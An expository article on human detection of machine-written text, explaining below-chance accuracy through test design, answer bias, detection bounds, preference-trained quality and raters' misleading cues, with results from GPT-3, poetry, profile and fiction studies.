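# Why people can score below chance when judging whether a text was written by a machine

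## How detection is tested and what a score below 50 percent means

Language models are computer programs that write by predicting one piece of text after another. Their output has become hard to tell from human writing, and researchers have run many experiments in which people, called *raters*, read texts and judge whether a human or a machine wrote them. Text from a language model is called *generated text*. A rater's *accuracy* is the share of correct judgments across all the texts, both human and generated. When half of the texts come from each source, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent, which is called the *chance level*.

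Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that human raters in earlier studies generally performed close to chance. But many individuals scored below 50 percent in a 2020 experiment with news articles from GPT-3, and raters as a group did so in a later study of poetry. This seems odd, since those raters would have done better by guessing at random.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by having a questioner exchange written messages with it and with a person, then try to identify each. He predicted that by the end of the century an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Some later discussions turned this prediction into a target for the machine of fooling 30 percent of questioners. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) argues for a target of 50 percent instead,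 because questioners who are fooled less often than that are still doing better than chance.

### The two designs

In a *single-text test*, the rater sees one text at a time and judges whether a human or a machine wrote it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes a careful version. Each rater judged 60 articles, 30 by humans and 30 by language models. Every human article had a generated counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a comparable length, so topic and length provided few clues. Raters saw the articles in random order and did not know that the articles formed pairs.

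In a *paired test*, the rater compares a human with a machine and must say which is which. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (the journal version is *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*), took Czech texts from a large collection and had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue the first part of each. Each of the 254 raters judged 17 pairs, with about 100 words of the machine's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one. Paired tests can also use live conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had questioners chat with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes before deciding which was the human.

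In a paired test, guessing gives 50 percent because one of the two possible answers is right. For a single-text test, suppose a fraction h of the texts is human and a rater calls each text human with probability q, regardless of its content. The expected accuracy is hq + (1 − h)(1 − q). If h is one half, this equals one half no matter how often the rater says "human".

When a test has unequal numbers of human and machine texts, a reader's score can depend heavily on which answer they favor. One of Laubrock's collections contained 61 human and 239 generated German chat messages. Answering "machine" every time would score 80 percent, while answering "human" every time would score 20 percent. A score below 50 percent is therefore informative only if the classes are balanced or the researcher calculates accuracy separately for each class and averages the two.

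Jones and Bergen give two reasons to prefer the paired design. The rater can compare the machine with an actual person instead of relying only on a mental picture of how people behave. The rater also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, so they can't judge both to be human. Accuracy tends to be higher with pairs, though it is hard to say by how much. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, found 57 percent accuracy for texts on their own and 78 percent for social media comments side by side, but these were different materials. Signal detection theory, the usual statistical model of such judgments, predicts only about 61 percent for pairs of texts from raters as sensitive as theirs were on single texts, so the comments were probably easier to judge.

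### Answer bias

A rater who answers "human" every time in a balanced single-text test scores 0 percent on the generated texts, 100 percent on the human texts and 50 percent overall. These answers carry no information about the texts, but someone who looked only at the generated texts would conclude that the machine had fooled the rater every time. *Answer bias* is a tendency to give one answer regardless of the text.

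It helps to work with *pass rates*. The pass rate of a source, human or machine, is the share of judgments in which raters call it human. Write H for the pass rate of the human texts and M for that of the generated ones. In a balanced test,

accuracy = ½ + ½(H − M).

Accuracy falls below 50 percent exactly when raters call the generated texts human more often than they call the human texts human. Answer bias cannot cause this. If a rater ignores the text in a fraction b of the judgments and says "human", both kinds of text are called human more often, and the gap between the two rates is multiplied by 1 − b. The gap reaches zero when b is 1, but it never changes sign.

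Raters in the study by Chein and colleagues correctly identified 61 percent of human texts and 53 percent of generated ones, so the pass rates (the shares judged human) were 61 and 47 percent. They leaned towards answering "human", but could also tell the sources apart a little.

Reading a machine's pass rate without the human pass rate has caused a good deal of confusion. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an experiment in which each questioner talked to a single partner, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of its games, and real people passed in 66 percent of theirs. The first figure alone looks like pure guessing, but with equal numbers of human and machine partners, the two would give an accuracy of about 58 percent. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* uses a measure called "humanness",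 the share of labels on a generated item that are "human". Nine of 13 models reached at least 50 percent, which the study takes as a sign that people cannot tell their output from human writing. That inference also depends on how often the same raters would call human writing human, which the measure leaves out.

One cannot assume that the human pass rate, or how often raters judge real people to be human, is close to 100 percent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* attributes the low human pass rate to changing assumptions about AI, since people who expect more of machines should mistake humans for machines more often. Because these assumptions change, the human pass rate has to come from the same raters, at the same time, as the machine's.

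Paired tests avoid the problem because the rater must label one source human and the other machine. The machine's pass rate and the raters' accuracy then add up to 100 percent. Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young internet user in their experiment. Questioners judged it to be the human 73 percent of the time, so their accuracy was 27 percent. Raters may still favour the text on the left or the one shown first, but this bias cancels out if each source appears equally often in each position.

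### One rater, one text or a whole group

"Below chance" can be a claim about a person, about a text or about a population of raters, and the three need different evidence.

The binomial distribution can be used to check whether one rater's score is too low to be bad luck. Someone who guesses on 17 pairs gets four or fewer right, a score under 25 percent, about 2.5 percent of the time. With 60 texts, getting 22 or fewer right, or about 37 percent, is about equally rare. A score on the shorter test must therefore be lower to be equally strong evidence against guessing. Even then, two or three in a hundred guessers will score that low, and a researcher who looks for the worst scorers will find them. Testing those raters again on fresh texts can show whether they still score below chance.

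Clinicians already use this reasoning to detect people who feign a disability. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that real impairment leads to scores around chance, while people who deliberately avoid the right answer score below it. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly asked which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and the suspect chose wrongly more than ten times in a row. Guessing produces ten straight misses only about once in a thousand attempts, so the suspect must have known which set was worth more.

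Raters of texts normally have no motive to fail, so a score like that would point to an honest, repeated mistake. It could also point to an error by the researcher. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, lists systematic technical or procedural errors among the problems that a score under the lower limit can indicate. In a detection study, the obvious error of this kind is a data file with the labels swapped. Laubrock had reason to check for this because several language models did badly on the German chat messages, and found that human raters in a separate experiment could sort the same messages in the right direction.

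The weakest of the three claims is that people score below chance on a single text. It requires many raters to judge that text and most of them to be wrong. Some human texts are of a kind that machines produce more often than people do. Even the best possible detector would get such a text wrong every time, because it can only name the likelier source. If most people misjudge an article, it may only mean that the article is unusual.

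A group's score counts as below chance only if the average over many raters and many texts is below 50 percent by more than sampling error. The calculation must treat both the raters and the texts as samples, because even ten thousand judgments of ten texts are evidence about only those ten texts.

A group average can hide people who score below chance. The Czech raters who received no feedback during the test averaged 55.4 percent, slightly better than chance, yet Milička and colleagues found several among them who were consistently wrong. An average of exactly 50 percent could in principle come from a group in which half the people identified the texts correctly and the other half mistook human texts for machine texts and machine texts for human ones.

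### The best possible detector

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, models detection as two lotteries over all possible texts, one for human writers and one for the machine. The detector receives a text that is equally likely to come from either lottery and must say which one it came from. How well any detector can do depends on how much the lotteries differ, as measured by the *total variation distance*, or TV. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest gap, over all collections of texts, between the probability that a human text falls into the collection and the probability that a generated text does. TV is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both.

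The best detector names, for each text, whichever source is more likely to produce it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) includes a proof that no other rule beats this one. Its accuracy is

(1 + TV)/2.

Since TV is never negative, the best detector never does worse than 50 percent.

The same reasoning turns a bad score into evidence about the texts. Any rater has, in effect, a collection of texts that he or she would call human. The pass rates H and M are the probabilities that a human text and a generated text fall into it, so the gap between them cannot exceed TV, whichever of the two is larger. If a is the accuracy, the formula for accuracy given earlier makes the gap |2a − 1|. Hence

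TV ≥ |2a − 1|.

The bound holds for a group too, because an average of such gaps cannot exceed TV either. In the poetry study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, accuracy was 46.6 percent. If that is the group's true accuracy, the two kinds of poem differ by a TV of at least 0.068. Reversing every answer the group gave would then raise accuracy to 53.4 percent, which would be impossible if nothing in the poems indicated their source.

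This is a lower limit. The true distance may be far larger, because the raters may miss most of it or some of their errors may cancel others. The distance is also specific to the sources in the test. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human prose, and that schoolchildren, novelists and scientists all write differently. If the human texts in an experiment happen to be older or harder than the generated ones, that difference also counts towards TV.

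A paired test gives the detector more information than a single-text test because it shows one text drawn at random from each source. A construction in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the best detector can then reach an accuracy of ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. A reliable accuracy of 40 percent therefore implies a TV of at least 0.2 in a single-text test, but only at least about 0.11 in a paired one.

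### Information read the wrong way round

A score reliably below 50 percent means that the texts contain information about their source and that raters take signs of one source as signs of the other. A score of 50 percent is much harder to interpret. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible causes: the texts may contain nothing that distinguishes the sources, or they may contain plenty that raters fail to use.

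Experiments by Zhao and colleagues include a clear case of below-chance scoring, although the rater was a machine. They paired human and GPT-4 answers to questions about short stories and asked GPT-4 to find sometimes the machine's answer and sometimes the human's. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and repetition could separate the two sources with 98 percent accuracy. Length was the most useful feature because GPT-4 wrote longer answers. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer under both instructions, so it scored above chance when looking for the machine's answer and well below chance when looking for the human's. Human raters of the same pairs associated length with the machine under both instructions and scored above chance each time.

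People show signs of the same thing. Among the Czech raters without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and was below 50 percent when they were most certain. If they had been guessing at random, their accuracy should not have depended on their confidence, so whatever made them feel sure was misleading them.

A judge can score below 50 percent by applying a lesson that is correct for other kinds of text. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a language model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages, where what it had learned from news was misleading.

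## The argument that text better than human writing will be taken for human

Raters might score below 50 percent because a machine writes better than people do. OpenAI suggested this in a footnote in the paper that introduced its language model GPT-3. The footnote concerns a 2020 experiment in which people tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones.

### The GPT-3 news experiment

OpenAI's researchers chose 25 articles, averaging 215 words, from the news site newser.com. They gave the titles and subtitles to eight language models, which wrote articles to match. The models ranged in size from 125 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to the 175 billion of GPT-3 itself. Each model also received three earlier news articles as examples of the genre. It wrote five versions of every article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human original, so the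 researchers could not pick the best by hand.

About 80 people in the United States took a quiz for each model. The quiz included all 25 titles, about half with the human article and half with the generated one, and a second version swapped them. Raters answered on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers excluded the "I don't know" answers when they calculated accuracy.

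"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also included deliberately bad articles to test how people would do on easy material. A small model wrote these articles without being given examples, and it chose its words more randomly. Raters scored 86 percent on quizzes with these articles. Accuracy was 76 percent for the smallest of the eight models, between 60 and 68 percent for the next five, 55 percent for the second largest and 52 percent for GPT-3, the largest. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-3 was 49 to 54 percent, so the raters may have done no better than guessing.

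Longer articles did not help raters recognize GPT-3's writing. In a second experiment, the human articles came from the news agency Reuters and averaged 569 words, while GPT-3's averaged 498. Raters scored 88 percent with the deliberately bad articles and again 52 percent with GPT-3's. Haste doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because raters in the first experiment spent more time on articles from larger models.

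Some generated articles were much more convincing than others. People correctly identified one GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12 percent of the time. They identified even the easiest GPT-3 article only 61 percent of the time. These figures cover only generated articles, so a habit of answering "human" may have lowered them.

The researchers treated detection as a test of quality. They reasoned that language models learn to match human text, so a good model's text should be hard to tell from text written by people. On that view, the best a model can do is bring readers' accuracy down to 50 percent, the level of chance. In a footnote, they add that accuracy might drop below 50 percent if a model consistently wrote texts "more impressive than human articles". They also note that many participants had already scored below 50 percent, although on a 25-question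 quiz many people would do so just by guessing.

The footnote uses the phrase "more impressive" rather than "more fluent". *Fluency* is how smoothly and correctly a text reads, which is only one part of quality. A flawless text can be dull, and some people treat flawlessness as suspicious. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sorted people's explanations for their judgments of pictures and poems, and one of its categories was polish, with phrases such as "too perfect" and "too smooth". The footnote's argument depends on a quality that readers admire and associate with people.

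### From better writing to worse scores

The footnote doesn't explain why impressive text would have this effect. The argument seems to depend on three premises: raters take high quality as a sign of a human author, the machine's texts have more of that quality than the human texts in the test, and nobody tells the raters when they are wrong. If all three hold, and raters have little other evidence, they will call the machine's texts human more often than the human ones and will keep doing so.

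A simple model shows how far accuracy would fall. Suppose a rater gives each text a quality score. The scores of human and generated texts follow normal distributions with means μH and μM and the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The rater answers "human" whenever the score is above the midpoint between the two means.

A human text then passes as human with probability Φ((μH − μM)/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A generated text passes with probability Φ((μM − μH)/2), which is one minus the pass rate of the human texts. Putting both pass rates into the earlier formula, ½ + ½(H − M), gives

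accuracy = Φ((μH − μM)/2).

If both sources write equally well, accuracy is 50 percent. If the machine's mean quality is higher by 0.2 standard deviations, accuracy is Φ(−0.1), or 46 percent. This advantage is small, since a random generated text would be better than a random human text only about 56 percent of the time.

In a paired test, the rater names the better of the two texts as the human one. The difference between the two scores has a mean of μH − μM and a standard deviation of √2, so

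accuracy = Φ((μH − μM)/√2).

When raters see the texts side by side, the same advantage of 0.2 lowers their accuracy to 44 percent. This kind of comparison usually helps raters, but here it makes their mistake more consistent.

| Machine's advantage in standard deviations | Accuracy, single-text test | Accuracy, paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 44% |
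| 0.5 | 40% | 36% |
| 1 | 31% | 24% |

A rater's accuracy is lowest when the cut-off for answering "human" is at the midpoint between the average scores of human and machine texts. If machine texts score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, accuracy at that cut-off is about 46 percent. A rater who answers "human" only when a text scores a full standard deviation above the midpoint will call most texts of both kinds machine-written, and accuracy rises to about 48 percent. Answer bias again moves accuracy towards 50 percent but not above it.

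The model also assumes that raters judge only by quality. Suppose they add a second score, with the same spread, for a cue that is more common in human texts, such as a specific personal detail. Let e be the average human advantage on that cue and d the machine's average advantage in quality. If the two scores are independent, accuracy in a single-text test becomes Φ((e − d)/(2√2)), which falls below 50 percent only if the machine's advantage in quality is larger than the human advantage on the cue.

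### An earlier version for images

The idea that a machine's output could seem more human or more real than genuine examples is older than GPT-3. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test for image generators. Each evaluator saw 50 real and 50 generated images, knew the proportion, and judged every image real or fake with no time limit. The score was the percentage of wrong answers. A score above 50 percent meant the generated images looked "more real than real" ones, which Zhou and colleagues called hyper-realism.

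The highest score was 50.7 percent, for small pictures of faces generated by a program called StyleGAN. Evaluators accepted 62.2 percent of the generated faces as real and 60.7 percent of the real ones. The difference is in the direction expected under hyper-realism, but it could easily be chance, because the confidence interval for the score ran from 48.2 to 53.1 percent. The evaluators were not careless, since they had to classify at least 65 percent of both real and fake images correctly in a qualifying round and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

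These faces were only 64 pixels wide. When evaluators compared StyleGAN's 1,024-pixel-wide faces with real photographs of the same size, the score was 27.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that hyper-realism is relative to the real images in the test, and that low resolution makes some of those look less realistic. Similarly, a model may produce better text than the human writing in an experiment because the model is very good or because that writing is poor.

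### Do people take quality as a sign of a human author?

The best direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI and were asked to name a favorite. People called their own favorite human 76.6 percent of the time, while others called the same pictures human 54.6 percent of the time. After allowing for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favorite. The association was almost the same for AI-made favorites as for human ones, so it did not come only from people recognizing famous paintings.

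A reanalysis of data from the poetry study showed a similar pattern. In that study, 230 people rated how good each poem was on a seven-point scale before judging who wrote it. Each extra point went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in "human" answers. For accuracy to fall from 50 to 46 percent, people must answer "human" 8 percentage points more often for machine poems than for human ones. If the whole association were due to quality influencing the judgment, the machine's poems would have to be about 0.7 points better on that scale to produce this gap.

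The argument depends on people thinking "this is good, so a person wrote it". They may, but they may also enjoy a poem more because they already believe that a person wrote it. Something else, such as a sense that the poem has a purpose, could make them both like it more and think it human, or they may want their answers to agree. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Having people rate the poems before they judge authorship does not settle the matter, since readers can form a suspicion about the author while reading.

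The picture test also shows that a tendency to take works people like for human ones is not enough to bring accuracy below 50 percent. Among their favorites, people called 87 percent of the human pictures and 68 percent of the AI-made ones human. Other people who judged the same pictures called 65 and 46 percent of them human. Liking a picture raised both rates by about 22 points and left the gap between them at 19. Liking lowers accuracy only if people like the machine's works more often than the human ones. AI-made pictures were slightly more common among the favorites (55.6 percent) than among the other pictures the same people judged (52.2 percent), but other cues outweighed this difference, and average accuracy was about 60 percent.

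For prose, Milička and colleagues asked their Czech raters which text in each pair was easier to read before asking which was human. Among raters who received no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the text they found easier was the human one, so they evidently tended to pick the easier text as human. Ease of reading is closer to fluency than to impressiveness, so even plain readability can lead people to take machine text for human, at least if they don't find smooth writing suspicious. These raters still averaged slightly above 50 percent, which again suggests that they also had some valid cues.

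### Do machines write better than the people in the test?

Whether readers judge generated text to be better than human writing depends on the reader and on how the researchers prepared the model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs imitated the styles of 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions and sample passages. Readers saw a human passage and a generated one side by side, without labels, and chose the better one.

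The 516 general readers, all with college degrees, favored the models' writing, choosing it 50 to 62 percent of the time depending on the model. But the trained writers, who also served as readers but never judged their own work, strongly preferred the human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a closely related analysis that counts majority votes, reports that experts judged the human passage better in 82.7 percent of the comparisons.

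The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. This reversed the trained writers' preference. According to the study's statistical model, they would now choose the generated passage 58 percent of the time, and general readers would choose it 70 percent of the time.

These readers chose the better passage and did not have to say which was human, but their choices suggest what the argument would predict. If raters in a paired test always named the passage they preferred as the human one, they would be wrong whenever they preferred the machine's. With the fine-tuned models, trained writers would then be right 42 percent of the time and general readers 30 percent. With the models that had only instructions and examples, trained writers would score far above 50 percent. So the argument may hold for one group of readers and not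 for another, even when both read the same texts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that 54 percent of the more than 86,000 readers who took a New York Times quiz preferred the AI-written text. But the newspaper had asked an AI model to choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, objects that the machine chose the human samples and that some were not especially good. The result shows that readers can prefer a machine's writing to human passages it chose, which is easier to achieve than writing text they prefer to good human writing in general.

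The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked readers to rate the quality of eight stories of about 350 words and judge whether each was written by AI or a human. Some were by AI and the others by established fantasy authors, including Lawrence. Lawrence (2025) reported about 3,000 votes on whether the first story was human, with fewer for later questions. Readers preferred the AI stories but could not reliably tell them from the human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. If readers had simply taken the better stories for human, they should have scored below chance. But eight stories are too few to say much about machine and human writing in general.

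### Why imitation should stop at 50 percent

If a machine imitated people perfectly, the total variation distance between its text and theirs would be zero, and raters' accuracy could not fall below 50 percent. Accuracy can fall lower only if the machine's text differs from that of the human writers in the test, in ways that raters take to be human.

In the usual first stage of training, models learn to predict words in very large collections of text (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*), which gives no obvious reason for such a difference. GPT-3 in 2020 had only this kind of training. The decline in accuracy from 76 to 52 percent as the models grew is therefore what one would expect from improving imitation, and it does not suggest that accuracy would have fallen below 50 percent with a still larger model. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in image generation, measuring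 error rates of 29.5, 45.9 and then 50.3 percent during StyleGAN's training.

But a model can write better than the human texts in a test by imitating better writers. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the fine-tuned models learned from books by prize-winning authors, while the comparison texts were imitations of those authors by talented writers at an earlier stage of their careers. Even a model that only copied its training text could have an advantage here. Similarly, a news model that imitates the best newspapers might write better articles than the hurried ones on an ordinary website. Accuracy below 50 percent would then mean that the model's text was better than these particular human texts, though no better than the writing it had learned from.

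Another way is to leave out what is unusual. The truncation trick, a common technique, keeps an image generator close to its most typical outputs. The images vary less, so they match the full range of real photographs less well, but each one tends to look more convincing. With large pictures of faces, the technique raised people's error rate in judging StyleGAN from 19.0 to 27.6 percent. Methods of choosing a language model's next word can also favor likely wording over rare wording.

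Even without such a technique, models may tend towards typical prose. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that human news writers differed more from one another than from language models, as if each model wrote like an average writer. Raters might find average prose pleasant because it lacks individual writers' awkward habits, but they might also find it bland, so this departure from human writing does not guarantee an advantage.

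### Training on human preferences

Most chatbots are trained further with rewards for answers people prefer, which is a more direct reason to expect their text to be better than the human examples. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this kind of training on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared the model's summaries with ones written by the people who had posted. To train the model, they hired people to compare summaries and trained a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which summary people would prefer. They then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

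People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Stiennon and colleagues explain that imitation encourages a model to reproduce all its human examples, including the poor ones, whereas a model that learns from preferences can avoid them. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred a larger preference-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65 percent of the time.

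This method is mathematically related to the model of quality scores. During training, the language model receives the reward r for a text minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier, imitative version. The penalty is β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the new version produces the text, π₀ is the probability that the old version did, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each text's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so good texts become more common and bad ones rarer.

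Suppose that the old version imitated people perfectly, that quality scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and that the reward was exactly the quality that raters see. The new version's scores would have the same spread but a mean higher by 1/β. With β equal to 5, the machine's advantage would be 0.2, and raters who took higher quality as a sign of human authorship would score 46 percent. Real reward models only estimate what people like, and training doesn't reach the ideal solution, but the calculation shows how a model can start as a perfect imitator and end up above the human average in quality.

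Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this kind of training also leaves new traces. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports that preference training improved a model's answers, as judged by programs standing in for human readers, but also made them longer, more repetitive and easier for automatic detectors to recognize. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, an old model without such training, matched human style well on a measure where most other models failed.

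Some of the differences between human and generated text are large. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a comparison of the two on 66 features of language. Models tuned to follow instructions used present participle clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used the words "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Versions of Meta's Llama models without this tuning were closer to human writing.

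The traces also depend on the company that trains the model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. Further training eliminated them from essays by one of Meta's models, while text from an OpenAI model contained about 14 per thousand words. A reader who relies on a single feature may therefore recognize text from one company's model and miss text from another's.

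Preference training can make text both better and easier to recognize as machine-written. Which effect matters more depends on what the reader notices. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers liked a passage less the more confidently an automatic detector identified it as generated. General readers showed no such dislike. The argument is most plausible for them, because they see the quality and may overlook the signs that a machine wrote the text. After models were fine-tuned on an author's books, the detector identified only 3 percent of the generated passages, compared with 97 percent before, and the trained writers' objection largely disappeared.

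### When quality gives the machine away

A rater who learns that machines write better can reverse the rule and answer "machine" when a text is unusually good, which raises accuracy in the model of quality scores from 46 percent to 54. Accuracy therefore falls below 50 percent only when raters have outdated or otherwise mistaken beliefs about machine writing.

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) may show people taking better text for human writing. Participants rated unlabeled moral judgments by humans and by a computer, and only 2.5 percent guessed without prompting that some came from a machine. Participants rated the computer's passages better overall and judged their author to be more intelligent, fair and trustworthy. Once told that a computer had written some of the passages, they identified these at a rate better than chance. The study suggests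 that the passages' higher quality may have helped participants recognize them, although it allows for other explanations.

Feedback also weakens the habit of taking the better text as human. Milička and colleagues told half of their raters after each pair whether they had been right. These raters' odds of a correct answer were about three times as high when they found the human text easier to read, compared with almost eight times for the raters without feedback. The raters who got feedback still leaned towards the easier text, and their average accuracy was 65.1 percent.

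People's opinions of machines may have a similar effect without any feedback. In the picture test, Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to call a picture human when it was their favorite, but less so if they thought highly of AI art. The difference was 16.6 percentage points among people with the most positive opinion of AI art and 24.8 among those with the most negative.

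## The view that raters hold false beliefs about how machines write

The quality argument rests on one belief, that good writing comes from people. Raters hold many other beliefs about how machines write, and on this view they fail because these beliefs lead them to look for the wrong signs. A machine's text can then pass as human without being well written. If people think a computer would never mention its grandchildren, a program that does so may be judged human however dull the rest of its text is.

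A *cue* is a feature of a text that a rater takes as a sign of its source. A cue is valid if it points to the right source, misleading if it points to the wrong one, and empty if it is equally common in human and generated texts. The earlier model of quality scores extends to any number of cues. Suppose a rater adds up independent cues with the same spread, giving cue i a weight wᵢ that is positive if he or she takes it as a sign of a human. Let δᵢ be the average lead of human texts on that cue, in standard deviations. With the cut-off at the midpoint between the two average totals,

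accuracy = Φ(Σwᵢδᵢ / (2√Σwᵢ²)).

A rater who uses one valid cue, on which human texts lead by 0.4, scores 58 percent. Adding three empty cues of equal weight adds noise and lowers this to 54 percent, but empty cues alone can never push accuracy below 50 percent. Accuracy falls to 47 percent if the rater instead adds one misleading cue on which machine texts lead by 0.6, which is the role of quality in the quality argument.

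A low opinion of machines cannot by itself explain scores below chance, because it only biases raters toward one answer. Raters must also be wrong about particular features of machine writing, and those errors must outweigh what they get right.

### Profiles from job, dating and lodging sites

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied online profiles, the short descriptions people post of themselves. Their six experiments had 4,600 participants and used 7,600 profiles. The human profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job site Guru.com. The researchers trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on profiles from these sites and had them write new ones.

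In the three main experiments, each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them generated, on a five-step scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The analysis counted "not sure" as suspecting a machine. Accuracy was between 50 and 52 percent. Offering half of the participants in the dating experiment a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of 12 profiles right made no difference to accuracy, and neither did telling half of those in the job experiment after every answer whether it was correct.

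The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak, but they made far too many judgments for it to be luck. Since they were right only about half the time, they must share some rules that do not work. But because their agreement was weak, much of the variation in their answers must have come from something other than shared rules.

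To find the rules participants used, Jakesch and colleagues asked them to explain one of their judgments. About 40 percent of the explanations concerned content, 28 percent grammar and 24 percent tone. People took family details and warmth as signs of a human author, and a monotonous or impersonal style as a sign of a machine. Some attributed grammatical errors to a poor program and others to a fallible person.

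People often misreport their own reasons, so the researchers also looked for rules in participants' answers. They measured about 180 features of the profiles and had 1,300 other people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then used a smaller set of features to fit two statistical models, one predicting whether participants would suspect a machine and the other whether a machine had written the profile. The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed as each feature increased.

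| Feature of the profile | Odds that raters suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23.3% | Valid |
| Repetition | +8.3% | +47.0% | Valid |
| Conversational words | −5.3% | −10.2% | Valid |
| Grammatical problems | +4.8% | −14.9% | Misleading |
| Rare word pairs | +4.2% | −33.4% | Misleading |
| Long words | +3.4% | −21.7% | Misleading |
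| Contractions | −5.3% | +13.4% | Misleading |
| Greater length | −9.6% | No clear link | Empty |
| Family words | −9.0% | No clear link | Empty |
| First-person pronouns | −7.5% | No clear link | Empty |
| References to the past | −6.2% | No clear link | Empty |
| Second-person pronouns | +5.9% | No clear link | Empty |
| Words linked to spontaneity | −5.4% | No clear link | Empty |
| Swear words | −3.1% | No clear link | Empty |

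Half of these cues did not indicate whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The misleading ones show that raters expected machines to write stiffly and make mistakes, but the models used more contractions, fewer long words and fewer unusual word combinations than people did. Repetition was a strong sign of machine writing, and raters noticed it but gave it too little weight.

Jakesch and colleagues estimate how well raters could have done with better rules. Their program labeled a profile as generated if at least a third of the people who had checked it found it nonsensical or repetitive. It was right 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for the participants. The comparison somewhat favors the program, which pooled the opinions of two or three people per profile while each participant judged alone, but it still shows that the profiles contained usable evidence of whether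 a machine wrote them.

### Choosing text to fit the cues

Raters in the main experiments scored at chance, with valid and misleading cues roughly cancelling out. If shared beliefs cause the errors, someone who knows those beliefs should be able to push accuracy below chance. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with about 200 new participants each. They generated many profiles and used programs trained on the earlier participants' answers to predict which ones people would take for human. They kept the top fifth and drew 100 for each type of site.

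Participants called the selected profiles human 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary generated profiles and 51.7 percent for profiles by real people. They called the selected job profiles human 71 percent of the time. By the formula for pass rates, accuracy would be about 43 percent in a balanced test with only human and selected profiles.

This is strong evidence that raters' errors are predictable enough to exploit. It is weaker evidence about ordinary machine text, which passed as human no more often than the human profiles did. The researchers also drew the human profiles at random. If they had selected them the way they selected the machine profiles, the human pass rate might have risen too, and the gap might have shrunk or disappeared.

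The selection also leaves some doubt about which cues made the profiles seem human. The researchers selected the dating profiles with the statistical model based on the listed features. They selected the lodging profiles with a small language model trained directly on participants' answers, and that model may have relied on any quality that people found human, including good writing.

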